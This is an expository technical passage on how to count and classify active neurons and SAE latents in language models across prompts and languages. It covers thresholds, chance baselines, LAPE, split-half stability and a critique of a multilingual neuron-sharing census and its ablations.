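Top-p lets the number of active neurons vary. The version that Szatkowski and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 adds up the absolute activations in a layer and keeps the largest until they reach a share p of the total. Suppose six neurons have activations of 6, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. The absolute values add up to 11, so with p at 80% the kept neurons must total at least 8.8. The first two are enough, with a total of 9. If all six activations were 1, the target would be 4.8 and five neurons would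 be active. A neuron with an activation of 1 is therefore inactive in the first case but can be active in the second, because the result depends on the other neurons.

Szatkowski and colleagues designed this method to find out how much computation a model can skip. They set the activations outside the kept set to zero and measure "critical sparsity", the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its original performance. They applied the method to the gate, the second projection, their product, and the block's input, and found no clear advantage in using the gate. This is another reason not to base a census on the gate alone, although they selected activations by size, while the gate test in published censuses uses the sign.

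Critical sparsity gives a practical test for any threshold. If setting all the "inactive" activations to zero makes the model much worse, the threshold is too high for "inactive" to mean "unimportant". A small drop in performance is weaker evidence that the threshold is acceptable, because an average over several tasks can hide damage to a rare ability that depends on a few units. Szatkowski and colleagues averaged over nine tasks and found that critical sparsity rose with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Comparing a small model with a large one may therefore give different results depending on whether p or the loss of performance is held constant.

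In a related test on Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the top-k neurons made the model's predictions much worse and produced a larger error in the blocks' outputs than using the average output every time. They think this error probably occurs because Gemma 3 rescales each block's output. After they trained a linear correction for each block, the model's predictions were closer to the original than those of a model using transcoders. The correction received only the kept neurons' output, so the other neurons' contribution was largely unimportant for the predictions or recoverable from the kept neurons.

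High thresholds also make neurons look more specific. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder units when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse than that when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. A census with a high threshold records mostly the strongest activations, and the texts that produce them have more in common with one another. It may therefore count many units as specific even though they activate more weakly on all sorts of text.

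### Learned thresholds in SAEs

SAE latents with a plain ReLU have exact zeros, but a latent with an activation of 0.001 still counts as active. Many newer SAEs use JumpReLU, which has a threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Training sets the threshold θ together with the SAE's other parameters. If θ is 300, an input of 299 gives 0 and an input of 301 gives 301. A census can still define "active" as non-zero, but every active latent has passed θ, which may be well above zero.

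Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how far active latents are above their activation thresholds. The study tests whether short descriptions of latents hold across languages, using 3,600 texts in English, Russian and Serbian. Karne applied an SAE with 16,384 latents to the layer 31 activations of Gemma-3-27B at the last token of each text. An average of 22.4 latents were active per text, giving 80,578 latent-text pairs. The thresholds ranged from about 201 to 5,198, with a median of 339. The median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% were within 10% of theirs.

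Karne concludes that non-zero latents are genuinely engaged, not noise around the threshold. This seems fair for most of the latent-prompt pairs. But raising every threshold by 10% would remove about 9,300 of the 80,578 pairs, and a latent that lost its only pair would move from specific to non-activated. The figures don't show how many latents would change class, because they count pairs and so give more weight to latents active on many prompts. They also cover only one layer and one SAE.

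The check doesn't include latents just below their thresholds either, although these matter for Karne's main result. Karne selected latents whose descriptions were about content and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In layer 31, these latents were inactive on the Serbian version in Cyrillic script 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for a reworded English sentence. Some of the inactive latents may have been at 95% of their threshold and others far below it, but JumpReLU outputs zero in both cases. A census has to save the values before JumpReLU to tell them apart.

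The choice of SAE also affects the count, because its developers decide how strongly to penalise activity during training. Karne repeated the comparison with SAEs trained to have more active latents per token. The sets of active latents were larger and noisier, but the main pattern was the same. Thresholds also differ between SAEs, and the ones that Karne used for Llama-3.1-8B have a single threshold for each layer. A census should therefore state which SAE it used and how its threshold works.

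### Running the census at several thresholds

No threshold is right for every purpose, so it's best to run the census at three or more thresholds and report the share of units in each class at each one. The invented example below gives the absolute activations of five units on six prompts.

| Unit | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
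| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| E | 6.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Three thresholds give three different censuses:

| Class | Above 0.1 | Above 1 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-activated | 0% | 20% (A) | 40% (A, D) |
| Specific | 0% | 20% (B) | 40% (B, C) |
| Partially shared | 0% | 20% (C) | 0% |
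| Broadly shared | 20% (D) | 20% (D) | 0% |
| All-shared | 80% (A, B, C, E) | 20% (E) | 20% (E) |

At a threshold of 0.1, nearly all the model's units seem to be shared, but at 4, specific units outnumber all-shared ones by two to one. Raising the threshold can change a 1 in the table to a 0 but never the reverse, so the non-activated share can't fall and the all-shared share can't rise. The shares of the other classes can rise or fall. Here the specific share rises from 0% to 40%, but it would fall back to zero at a threshold of 8, where no unit is active.

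For MLP neurons, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Store the activations in a form that allows several thresholds. For the any-token rule, it is enough to keep the highest and lowest activation of each neuron on each prompt. At 16 bits per number, this takes about 18 GB for Llama 3 8B and 10,000 prompts.
2. Multiply the activations by the lengths of the output vectors, and keep positive and negative ones separate if the model is gated.
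3. Choose the thresholds before looking at the classes. One way is to find the levels that 20%, 5% and 1% of all absolute values in a layer exceed. This adjusts for the size of activations in each layer but, unlike a percentile for each unit, still allows some units to be more active than others. It does hide differences in overall activity between layers.
4. At each threshold, set the inactive neurons to zero at every token and measure how much worse the model gets.
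5. Publish the class shares for every threshold and layer, along with the share of units that stay in the same class throughout.

The last figure is useful because the totals can stay the same while the units counted in them change. In the example, 20% of units are all-shared at thresholds of both 1 and 4, and the same unit qualifies each time. The share would also be 20% at both thresholds if a different unit had qualified at each.

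For JumpReLU latents, one can multiply every threshold by 1, 1.1, 1.5 and 2 in turn. In Karne's data, a factor of 1.67 would remove about half of the active pairs. Testing factors below 1 requires the values from before JumpReLU is applied, and shows how many latents count as inactive only because they narrowly missed the threshold.

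## Sorting units into classes

### Classes for single prompts

Let Sᵢ be the set of prompts that activate unit i, so that its size, |Sᵢ|, is the unit's prompt count. For P prompts and a cut-off of c prompts, the five classes are:

- Non-activated: |Sᵢ| = 0
- Specific: |Sᵢ| = 1
- Partially shared: 2 ≤ |Sᵢ| ≤ c
- Broadly shared: c < |Sᵢ| < P
- All-shared: |Sᵢ| = P

There is no agreed value for c. Wang and colleagues don't define a broadly shared class, so their partially shared class includes units active in anywhere from two to nine of ten languages. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) uses activation strength instead of a cut-off, and keeps only neurons that are among the most strongly active in their part of the model on every prompt in a small set. The simplest solution is to publish the number of units at each prompt count from 0 to P, so that readers can apply their own cut-off.

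The invented example below has six units and eight prompts, two each in French, code, arithmetic and chat. The cut-off c is 4, half the number of prompts.

| Unit | French 1 | French 2 | Code 1 | Code 2 | Arith. 1 | Arith. 2 | Chat 1 | Chat 2 | Count | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | all-shared |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | broadly shared |
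| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | partially shared |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | partially shared |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | partially shared |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | non-activated |

Units D and E have the same count and class but different patterns of activation. D is active on both French prompts and no others, as a unit with a French trigger would be. E is active on one French prompt and one code prompt. Those two prompts may share something that the groups don't capture, such as a quotation mark, or the combination may be a coincidence.

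Adding a ninth prompt can move units out of the all-shared and non-activated classes but never into them. If the new prompt doesn't activate A, A becomes broadly shared, with eight prompts out of nine. If it activates F, F becomes specific. B can never become all-shared, because two of the first eight prompts didn't activate it, and a unit that has been active once can never become non-activated. The classes in between can gain or lose units.

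Extending a census from 100 prompts to 1,000 can therefore reduce the shares of all-shared and non-activated units but not increase them. To compare two censuses of different sizes, researchers should draw random subsets of the larger prompt set, each the size of the smaller set, and reclassify the units on each subset.

### Classes for groups

When the prompts come in groups G₁ to Gₘ, the same definitions apply with groups in place of prompts. This requires a rule for when a unit counts as active on a group. There are three obvious ones:

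- Any prompt: the unit is active on at least one prompt in the group (Sᵢ ∩ G ≠ ∅).
- Every prompt: the unit is active on all prompts in the group (G ⊆ Sᵢ).
- Minimum share: the unit is active on more than a share r of the group's prompts (|Sᵢ ∩ G| / |G| > r).

The choice changes the class of three of the six units in the example:

| Unit | Groups, any prompt | Class | Groups, every prompt | Class |
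|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | all-shared | 4 | all-shared |
| B | 4 | all-shared | 2 | partially shared |
| C | 2 | partially shared | 1 | specific |
| D | 1 | specific | 1 | specific |
| E | 2 | partially shared | 0 | non-activated |
| F | 0 | non-activated | 0 | non-activated |

The any-prompt and every-prompt rules both get worse as the groups grow. Suppose a unit is active on 5% of all prompts, regardless of content. With 100 prompts per group, the any-prompt rule has a 99% chance of counting it as active on any given group, so it will usually look all-shared or nearly so. The every-prompt rule has the reverse problem, because a unit that is active on 99% of French prompts has only a 37% chance of being active on all 100 of them. The minimum-share rule depends much less on group size, which makes it the best default.

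Published censuses use different rules. Wang and colleagues take one text and its translations into the other languages, so each group has a single prompt and the any-prompt and every-prompt rules give the same result. They classify every neuron separately for each text and average the class shares over the texts, so a neuron can be all-shared for one text and specific for another. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses the every-prompt rule for its baseline set, where a neuron belongs to a language if its activation is above zero on every sentence in that language. A neuron can belong to several languages.

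A group label also doesn't show which property of the group a unit responds to. Unit D might respond to French, or only to accented letters. Wilam (2026) deals with this problem in *Calibrated concept profiles*, a study of how neurons in a coding model respond to elements of Python. To find neurons that respond to a "for" loop, Wilam compares prompts that contain the loop with prompts where the word "for" appears in another role, such as in a comment or a string. The surrounding code has a similar make-up in both sets. A neuron that responds only to the word will be equally active in both, so the comparison excludes it.

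### What chance alone produces

Even units that respond to nothing in particular will fall into all of these classes. If every unit is active on each of P prompts with probability q, independently of the others, the expected shares are:

- All-shared: q^P
- Non-activated: (1 − q)^P
- Specific: Pq(1 − q)^(P−1)

The second column of the table gives the results for q = 0.2 and P = 10. More than a quarter of the units are specific, although none has a trigger. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, about 3,850 would be specific.

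| Class | All units active on 20% of prompts | A tenth active on 99%, the rest on about 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-activated | 10.7% | 27.4% |
| Specific | 26.8% | 34.6% |
| Partially shared (2 to 5) | 61.8% | 28.0% |
| Broadly shared (6 to 9) | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| All-shared | about 0% | 9.0% |

In the third column, average activity is the same, but some units are active more often than others. A tenth of the units are active almost all the time, and the all-shared class rises from almost nothing to 9%. A census that finds 9% of units all-shared therefore shows that units differ in how often they are active, but not that they carry information common to all the prompts.

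The formulas also show why class shares change with the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues found more partially shared neurons when they increased the number of languages from three to nine, and concluded that more languages encourage more sharing. But if each neuron had an independent 20% chance of being active on each language, the share of neurons active on at least two languages but not all would still rise from 9.6% to 56.4%. The increase may reflect real sharing, but it isn't enough to show that more languages encourage it.

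A stricter baseline keeps each unit's own activation rate but shuffles which prompts activate it. In the example table, this means moving the ones in each row to random columns. The row sums stay the same, so the single-prompt classes don't change. The baseline can test whether units are specific to groups more often than their rates would predict.

The test gives only weak evidence that unit D is specific to a group. Eight prompts form 28 pairs, four of which are from the same group, so a unit that is active on two random prompts has a one in seven chance of looking specific to a group. With 100 prompts in ten equal groups, the chance falls to 9.1% for a unit active on two prompts, 0.7% for three, and about one in 30,000 for five. A unit active on one prompt always counts as specific to a group. It's therefore sensible to require at least three active prompts before giving a unit this label,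 and to report how many units fail this requirement.

To run the test, one shuffles every row 1,000 times, counts the group-specific units after each shuffle, and checks whether the real count exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. Wilam applies a similar rule to the labels of the two prompt sets, and does not use the measurements if the real result doesn't exceed the 95th percentile of results with shuffled labels.

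Shuffling each row separately ignores differences between prompts. If the French prompts are longer and activate twice as many units under the any-token rule, more units will seem specific to French than the shuffle predicts. A more careful shuffle preserves both the number of prompts that activate each unit (the row sums) and the number of units each prompt activates (the column sums). It finds two units and two prompts where one unit is active only on the first prompt and the other only on the second. It then swaps the two units' entries for those prompts, and repeats this many thousands of times.

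### Sorting by activation rates

Many papers on multilingual models sort neurons by how unevenly their activity is spread over languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the usual measure, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, they estimate the activation rate pₖ in language k from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, counting a neuron as active if its activation value after the nonlinear function is above zero (in gated models, this is the gate). They divide the rates by their sum and calculate the entropy of the result:

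p′ₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

LAPE = −(p′₁ log p′₁ + p′₂ log p′₂ + … + p′ₘ log p′ₘ)

LAPE is zero when a neuron is active in one language only, and reaches its maximum when the rates are equal in all languages. Four invented neurons and seven languages show how it behaves (with natural logarithms):

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Each of the other five | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0.75 |
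| 2 | 60% | 60% | 2% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.95 |

Neuron 1 counts as strongly French under LAPE. In a census with the any-token rule and long prompts, it would be all-shared.

Neuron 3 is hardly ever active but has the same LAPE as neuron 1. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues also require a high activation rate in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. This would also exclude a neuron that is active on 10% of French tokens and never in any other language, even though its LAPE is zero. The method therefore misses neurons that respond to less frequent features of a language.

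"Specific" has a looser meaning here than in a prompt count. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its LAPE is low enough. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but the per-language counts add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron belongs to about 1.5 languages on average.

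The more serious problem for a census is that LAPE can't measure how many neurons are language-specific. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so they would find about 1% in almost any model. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies this share from 1% to 5%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

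However, LAPE is good at finding neurons that matter for a language. When Tang and colleagues set the Chinese neurons of LLaMA-2 70B to zero, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. It was 4.18 when they set random neurons to zero instead. The rating for French fell less, from 4.19 to 3.56. They also tried a simpler rule in LLaMA-2 that selects neurons active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, and found no clear language-specific pattern. The rule doesn't depend on a neuron's activity in other languages, so an all-shared neuron can easily pass it.

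The same calculation works for other units and groups. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies it to neurons and SAE latents. *SEDATE* (2026) replaces the languages with two groups of texts, aggressive and non-aggressive, and selects the neurons with the lowest entropy among those that prefer aggressive text. It repeats this for each language and keeps the neurons selected in every language as a core set. These neurons are specific when texts are grouped by aggression and all-shared when they are grouped by language, so a class name is hard to interpret without knowing the grouping.

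### Sorting by whole distributions

An activation rate says nothing about how strong the activations are. A neuron with activations around 1 in English and around 5 in all other languages has a rate of 100% everywhere, so LAPE treats it as completely unspecific. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that can detect such neurons:

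1. For each neuron and language, estimate the distribution of the activations, including negative ones, from 100,000 tokens.
2. For each pair of languages, calculate the area that the two distributions share. It is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they are identical.
3. Divide the languages into two clusters so that the largest overlap between a language in one cluster and a language in the other is as small as possible.
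4. Select the neuron if this overlap is below a cut-off, and assign the neuron to the smaller cluster.

A neuron is single-language if the smaller cluster contains one language, and multi-language otherwise. A neuron can belong to a language because it is unusually inactive on text in that language, as in the English example, so these classes don't correspond directly to the classes from a prompt count. Because the cut-off is a percentile, the method, like LAPE, can't measure how common language-specific neurons are.

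Sorting the selected neurons into classes can show how they divide between languages. Of the neurons associated with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, 93.3% were multi-language neurons, and 57.6% were classed as Chinese–Japanese. Ablation supports this grouping. Replacing the activations of the 232 Chinese–Japanese neurons with their average in other languages raised the prediction loss by 1.24 on Chinese Wikipedia text and 0.92 on Japanese. Doing the same to the Chinese-only neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 0.01.

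The 93.3% figure depends on which languages were included. If Japanese had been left out, a neuron whose distributions in Chinese and Japanese differ from those in the other five languages could have counted as Chinese only, even though the model was the same. Tang and colleagues found an overlap of only about 25% between their Chinese and Japanese neurons, but they used different models as well as a different method, so we can't attribute the difference to the method alone.

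The new clustering method also found English neurons that LAPE missed. Ablating its English neurons raised the loss on English by 1.47, while ablating LAPE's caused no measurable damage. The clustering method kept its advantage when both methods selected the same number of neurons. LAPE was much less effective when applied to the product of the gate and the second projection, perhaps because the sign of that product is arbitrary.

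### Sorting by the strongest activations

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, classified neurons using only their strongest activations. Agaram is a language model they trained from scratch, mainly on Tamil. They ran it on 3,000 passages in Tamil script, 1,000 in Tanglish (Tamil typed in Latin letters, often mixed with English) and 2,000 in English, and found the 20 tokens that activated each neuron most. They counted a neuron as selective for a language if at least 16 of the 20 came from passages in that language. They left out neurons whose strongest activation was below 5% of their layer's median.

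| Model | Selective for Tamil script | Selective for English |
|---|---|---|
| Agaram 2.5B, preview version | 44% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 E2B with random weights | 2.5% | about 0% |

The last row is a control. A network with random weights has learned nothing about Tamil, so 2.5% is the method's result without any training. Much of this is probably due to the mix of text, since Tamil script makes up 54% of the tokens when Gemma's tokenizer splits the passages. If a neuron's top 20 tokens were a random sample, there would be a 1.5% chance that at least 16 came from Tamil-script passages. The same calculation for English gives at most 0.2%, and the control's result was 0.05%.

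Chance could produce a small class, so without the random-network control one might mistake it for evidence of specialisation. Kumaresan and colleagues also defined a mixed class for neurons that respond to Tamil in both scripts, with at least three activations from each script and at most three from English. They dropped this class because it was as common in the random network as in the trained models.

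The 14% in Gemma and the 44% in Agaram are both well above the control. The control has Gemma's architecture, not Agaram's, but Tamil script makes up only 45% of the tokens with Agaram's tokenizer, which lowers the figure expected from random sampling to about 0.15%. The difference between Agaram and Gemma is harder to explain because the models differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data, and Kumaresan and colleagues ran the analysis only once. Fine-tuning is an unlikely cause, since they found nearly the same class shares before and after it.

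A neuron that is selective for a language doesn't necessarily have a clear trigger. In a separate test, AI labellers judged that 30% of 120 sampled neurons in Agaram had one clear function, compared with 45–46% in the Gemma models. Agaram's lower figure may be partly due to the labellers' weaker Tamil.

These methods can give the same neuron three different labels. Suppose a neuron is weakly active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in every other language, but its 20 strongest activations are all on English legal text. An any-token census with long prompts would class it as all-shared, LAPE as French and the top-20 method as English. All three descriptions are accurate, so a report of a census has to state what its classes measure.

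### Comparing two halves of the prompts

A census should also show that its classes don't depend on the particular prompts used. The easiest test is to split the prompts randomly in half, classify the units separately on each half, and report how well the two classifications agree. Each group of prompts should contribute equally to both halves.

Overall agreement can be misleading. If 90% of units are non-activated in each half, two unrelated classifications would agree on at least 81% of units. It's better to report agreement for each class with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in the class in both halves divided by the number in the class in at least one. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, of which 500 are specific to French in one half and 480 in the other, with 300 in common. The index is 300/680, or 44%. If the two sets were unrelated, we would expect 24 units in common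 and an index of about 2.5%.

The definitions of some classes partly determine whether the two halves agree. A unit that is active on exactly one prompt in the full set is specific in one half and non-activated in the other, so the halves always disagree about it. Testing the stability of this class requires new prompts of the same kind. A unit that is all-shared in the full set is also all-shared in both halves, so checking only those units would give perfect agreement. A better check is to take the units that are all-shared in one half and measure what fraction are also all-shared in the other. That fraction can be low even when the underlying activation rates are stable, because a unit that is active on 98% of prompts in general has only a 36% chance of being active on all 50 prompts in a half.

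Random halves can also agree too well. If both contain prompts from the same template, or translations of the same text, a unit that responds to that template or text will replicate perfectly. Related prompts should therefore stay in the same half. Wilam generates two sets of prompts for each Python element from the same few core examples, with different surrounding code, and notes that comparing the two sets measures only the noise from the surrounding code. To estimate the variation between core examples, Wilam resamples them and repeats the calculation.

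The agreement between halves is also useful for comparing models. Wilam selects the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly to each Python element, and uses the overlap between the selections from the two prompt sets as a ceiling for comparisons between stages of training. Two random selections of 5% would overlap by 5%. Similarly, in a census, if the halves agree on 44% of French-specific units within one model, 40% agreement between two training stages, measured on prompt sets of the same size, is little evidence that the units have changed.

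## A four-class census of multilingual models

Wang and colleagues ran their census to find out how much a multilingual model shares neurons across languages. They published the study in June 2024 and revised it that October. The models are old, but the study is a good example because it combines the share of neurons in each class with a stability test and ablations.

Their main model was BLOOMZ-7B, a version of the multilingual model BLOOM with extra training in following instructions. They repeated parts of the census on BLOOM itself, XGLM, Llama 2 7B Chat and mT0. The ten languages were English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Chinese, and there were three tasks:

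- In XNLI, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is true, false or inconclusive. This task covers nine of the languages, without Portuguese.
- In fact probing, the model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". There are 348 examples.
- In cross-lingual knowledge editing, the model reads a passage that contains an altered fact and answers a question about it in another language. The correct answer is the one in the passage, even though it is false.

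Each example consists of one text and its translations. Wang and colleagues ran every language version through the model and counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero at the last token. They classified the neurons separately for each example, so a neuron could be partially shared for the sentence about France and specific for one about Japan. The published shares are averages over the examples.

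### Comparing the shares with chance

The second column of the table lists the XNLI shares for BLOOMZ-7B from the October version. The other two columns show the shares that simple models of chance would produce.

| Class | BLOOMZ-7B on XNLI | Every neuron active on 15% of inputs | Three groups with different rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-activated | 76.73% | 23% | 76.7% |
| Specific | 3.12% | 37% | 3.1% |
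| Partially shared (2 to 8 languages) | 10.30% | 40% | 10.3% |
| All-shared | 9.85% | about 0% | 9.9% |

The 15% follows from the class shares. They imply that the average neuron is active on between 12.5% of inputs, if the partially shared neurons are active in close to two languages, and 19.4%, if they are active in close to eight. Anywhere in this range, independent firing would leave at most about 30% of neurons non-activated and make at least 31% specific.

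BLOOMZ is clearly different. Its neurons tend to be active on either all nine versions of an example or none, and between half and four-fifths of the neurons active on a given input are all-shared.

One possible reason is that the nine versions have the same meaning. A neuron that responds to negated hypotheses in any language would be active on all nine when the hypothesis is negated and inactive when it isn't. This is the explanation that makes the census interesting, because it would mean that the model represents some meanings the same way in every language.

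Unequal base rates could produce the same shares. In the last column of the table, 9.85% of neurons are always active, 75.75% never are, and the other 14.4% have an independent 25.6% chance of being active on each version. Whether these neurons activate doesn't depend on a prompt's meaning or language, yet the shares match BLOOMZ's to within a tenth of a percentage point. I chose the group sizes and rates to fit, so the match isn't evidence that the model works this way, only that the four shares can't rule it out.

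A control with mismatched examples could separate the two explanations. It would replace the nine translations of one text with the English version of the first example, the German version of the second, the Spanish version of the third, and so on, then classify the neurons as before. If the proportion of all-shared neurons stayed near 10%, the content of the premise and hypothesis could not explain it. If it fell to 4%, shared content would account for roughly 6 of the 10 percentage points. The prompts would still have the same instructions and final question, so neurons that respond to those would remain all-shared. Testing for such neurons would require varying the wording of the instructions and question as well.

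### Differences between tasks, layers and models

In the June version's fact-probing results, over 20% of neurons are partially shared and under 1% are all-shared, whereas XNLI and knowledge editing have far more all-shared neurons. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning tasks involve more all-shared neurons, while recalling facts relies more on neurons tied to particular languages.

However, the prompts also end differently. The XNLI prompt ends with a question mark, which is the same character in most of these languages, and the knowledge-editing prompt ends with "Answer:". The English fact-probing prompt ends with "is", which is a different word in each language. Since the census records only the last token, identical endings could raise the share of all-shared neurons even if reasoning plays no part. Wang and colleagues suggest that final punctuation may explain why nearly 99% of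 first-layer neurons in BLOOMZ are non-activated in XNLI and knowledge editing.

Knowledge editing has a further problem because part of each prompt is always in English. In one version of the task, all ten prompts contain the same altered passage in English and only the question changes language. In the other version, only the passage changes language. Neurons that respond to the shared English text could then look independent of language. A fairer comparison would give all three tasks the same ending and translate the whole prompt.

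Differences between layers are easier to accept because every layer receives the same prompts. In BLOOMZ, the number of active neurons peaks around layer 6, declines through the middle layers, and rises again from about layer 28 to the end. In XNLI and knowledge editing, all-shared neurons are common in the lower layers but become steadily rarer after their peak. Partially shared neurons become more common and tend to outnumber them in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the upper layers retain more language-specific information, which is plausible because those layers have to produce a word in the right language.

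Part of the decline in the all-shared share may be due to lower activity. If 20% of a layer's neurons are active on each input and 10% are all-shared, half of the active neurons are all-shared. In a layer with 10% active and 5% all-shared, half of the active neurons are still all-shared, but the all-shared share is half as large. Dividing the all-shared share by the average share of neurons active per input removes this effect.

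The number of active neurons was about the same for every language. Wang and colleagues infer that neurons behave similarly across languages, but these totals don't show whether the languages activate the same neurons.

Shares also vary between models. In Llama 2 7B Chat, 22.42% of neurons were all-shared on XNLI, 17.48% partially shared, 4.75% specific and 55.35% non-activated. Part of the difference from BLOOMZ may come from neuron design. Wang and colleagues define a neuron's activation as its value immediately after the nonlinear function. In a gated model like Llama 2, that would be the gate alone, while BLOOMZ has plain GELU neurons.

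In the June version, BLOOMZ had more all-shared neurons on XNLI than BLOOM (about 30% against 20%, presumably in the layers where they are most common). Wang and colleagues suggest that instruction training aligns the languages and that this helps accuracy. But in their own test, adding two, four or six worked examples to the prompt improved performance on knowledge editing and left the class shares almost unchanged, so a model can get better at a multilingual task without a visible change in the census.

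### Stability across examples

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a neuron stays in the same class from one example to the next. In the fact-probing task, almost no neurons kept the same class on every example. They concluded that the meaning of the input determines how a neuron behaves.

This test is far too strict to support that conclusion. Suppose a neuron has a 99% chance of being in its usual class on any one example. The chance that it stays there on all 348 is 0.99³⁴⁸, or about 3%. Even with a 99.8% chance per example, it would keep its class throughout only half the time. The test therefore gives a result near zero both for neurons that are in their usual class 99% of the time and for neurons whose class is random on every example.

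Pairwise agreement is a better measure. It is the share of neurons that have the same class in two randomly chosen examples, averaged over many pairs. A neuron with a 99% chance of being in its usual class would have the same class in at least 98% of pairs.

As with two halves of a prompt set, some agreement would occur by chance. If every neuron drew its class at random with the XNLI shares as probabilities, two examples would agree on

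0.7673² + 0.0312² + 0.1030² + 0.0985² ≈ 61%

of neurons. Observed agreement of 80% would then be (80 − 61)/(100 − 61), or about half of the possible improvement over chance. For specific neurons, the language should match too, since a neuron that is specific to French on one example and to Thai on the next has kept its class but changed its behaviour.

The fact-probing prompts also make it hard to attribute a change of class to meaning. They all ask for a country's capital, with at least three wordings in each language. Two wordings can have the same meaning but end in different words, which is enough to change the activations at the last token. To find out whether wording or meaning matters more, one could compare two wordings for the same country, then two countries with the same wording.

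The test is even stricter for non-activated neurons, which must stay inactive on all ten versions of all 348 examples, or 3,480 inputs, to keep their class. A neuron that is active on one input in 1,000 has only about a 3% chance of doing so. In the June version, fewer than 10% of the non-activated neurons kept their class. A large number of rarely active neurons could produce this result, so it is consistent with the explanation based on unequal base rates. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign of distributed knowledge and warn against pruning neurons based on a few inputs.

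Another of their results confirms the warning. More than half of neurons were non-activated at the last token of a fact-probing input, but under 0.8% stayed inactive across all its tokens. Most neurons in the non-activated class are therefore active elsewhere in the same sentence.

The 0.8% is surprisingly low for such short prompts. "The capital of France is" has about six tokens, and if each neuron fired independently on 15% of tokens, 38% of neurons would stay inactive on all six. The opening tokens may account for much of the difference, since Cetin and colleagues found in another model that the first tokens activate far more neurons than later ones. Repeating the count without the first few tokens would test this.

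### Ablating each class

For the ablations, Wang and colleagues set all the neurons of one class to zero and measured accuracy on XNLI. They removed random neurons as a control. The October results for BLOOMZ-7B in English were:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of all neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8% |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 16.7% |
| Non-activated | 76.73% | 36.6% |
| Random | 15% | 53.1% |
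| Random | 75% | 36.0% |

Removing the all-shared neurons did far more damage than removing a larger number of random ones. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that all-shared neurons play a key role in producing correct answers.

But 16.7% is much too low for a model that has only lost the ability to judge the hypothesis. With three possible answers, guessing or always giving the same answer would score about 33%. Half that score suggests broken output, such as repeated fragments that contain none of the three answers. If the damaged model guessed at random whenever it gave a valid answer, 16.7% would mean that only half its outputs were valid. It could also score below 33% by systematically choosing wrong answers, but then its choices would have to depend on which answers were right.

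The results in the other languages make broken output an even more likely explanation. In the June version, accuracy in Turkish fell from 34.9% to 1.4% without the all-shared neurons. The intact model was already close to guessing, so it had almost no ability to lose on this task. It must have lost the ability to answer in the expected form. Researchers can check for this by reporting the share of valid answers separately, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the three answers, which works even when the generated text is nonsense.

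Accuracy near 33% is also hard to interpret, because it is close to guessing, and two models that guess can differ greatly in how badly they are damaged. English accuracy was 36.6% after removing the non-activated neurons and 36.0% after removing a random 75%, but these similar scores don't show that the damage was equal. The safer conclusion is that the non-activated neurons matter as a group, probably because zero ablation removes all their small negative activations at once.

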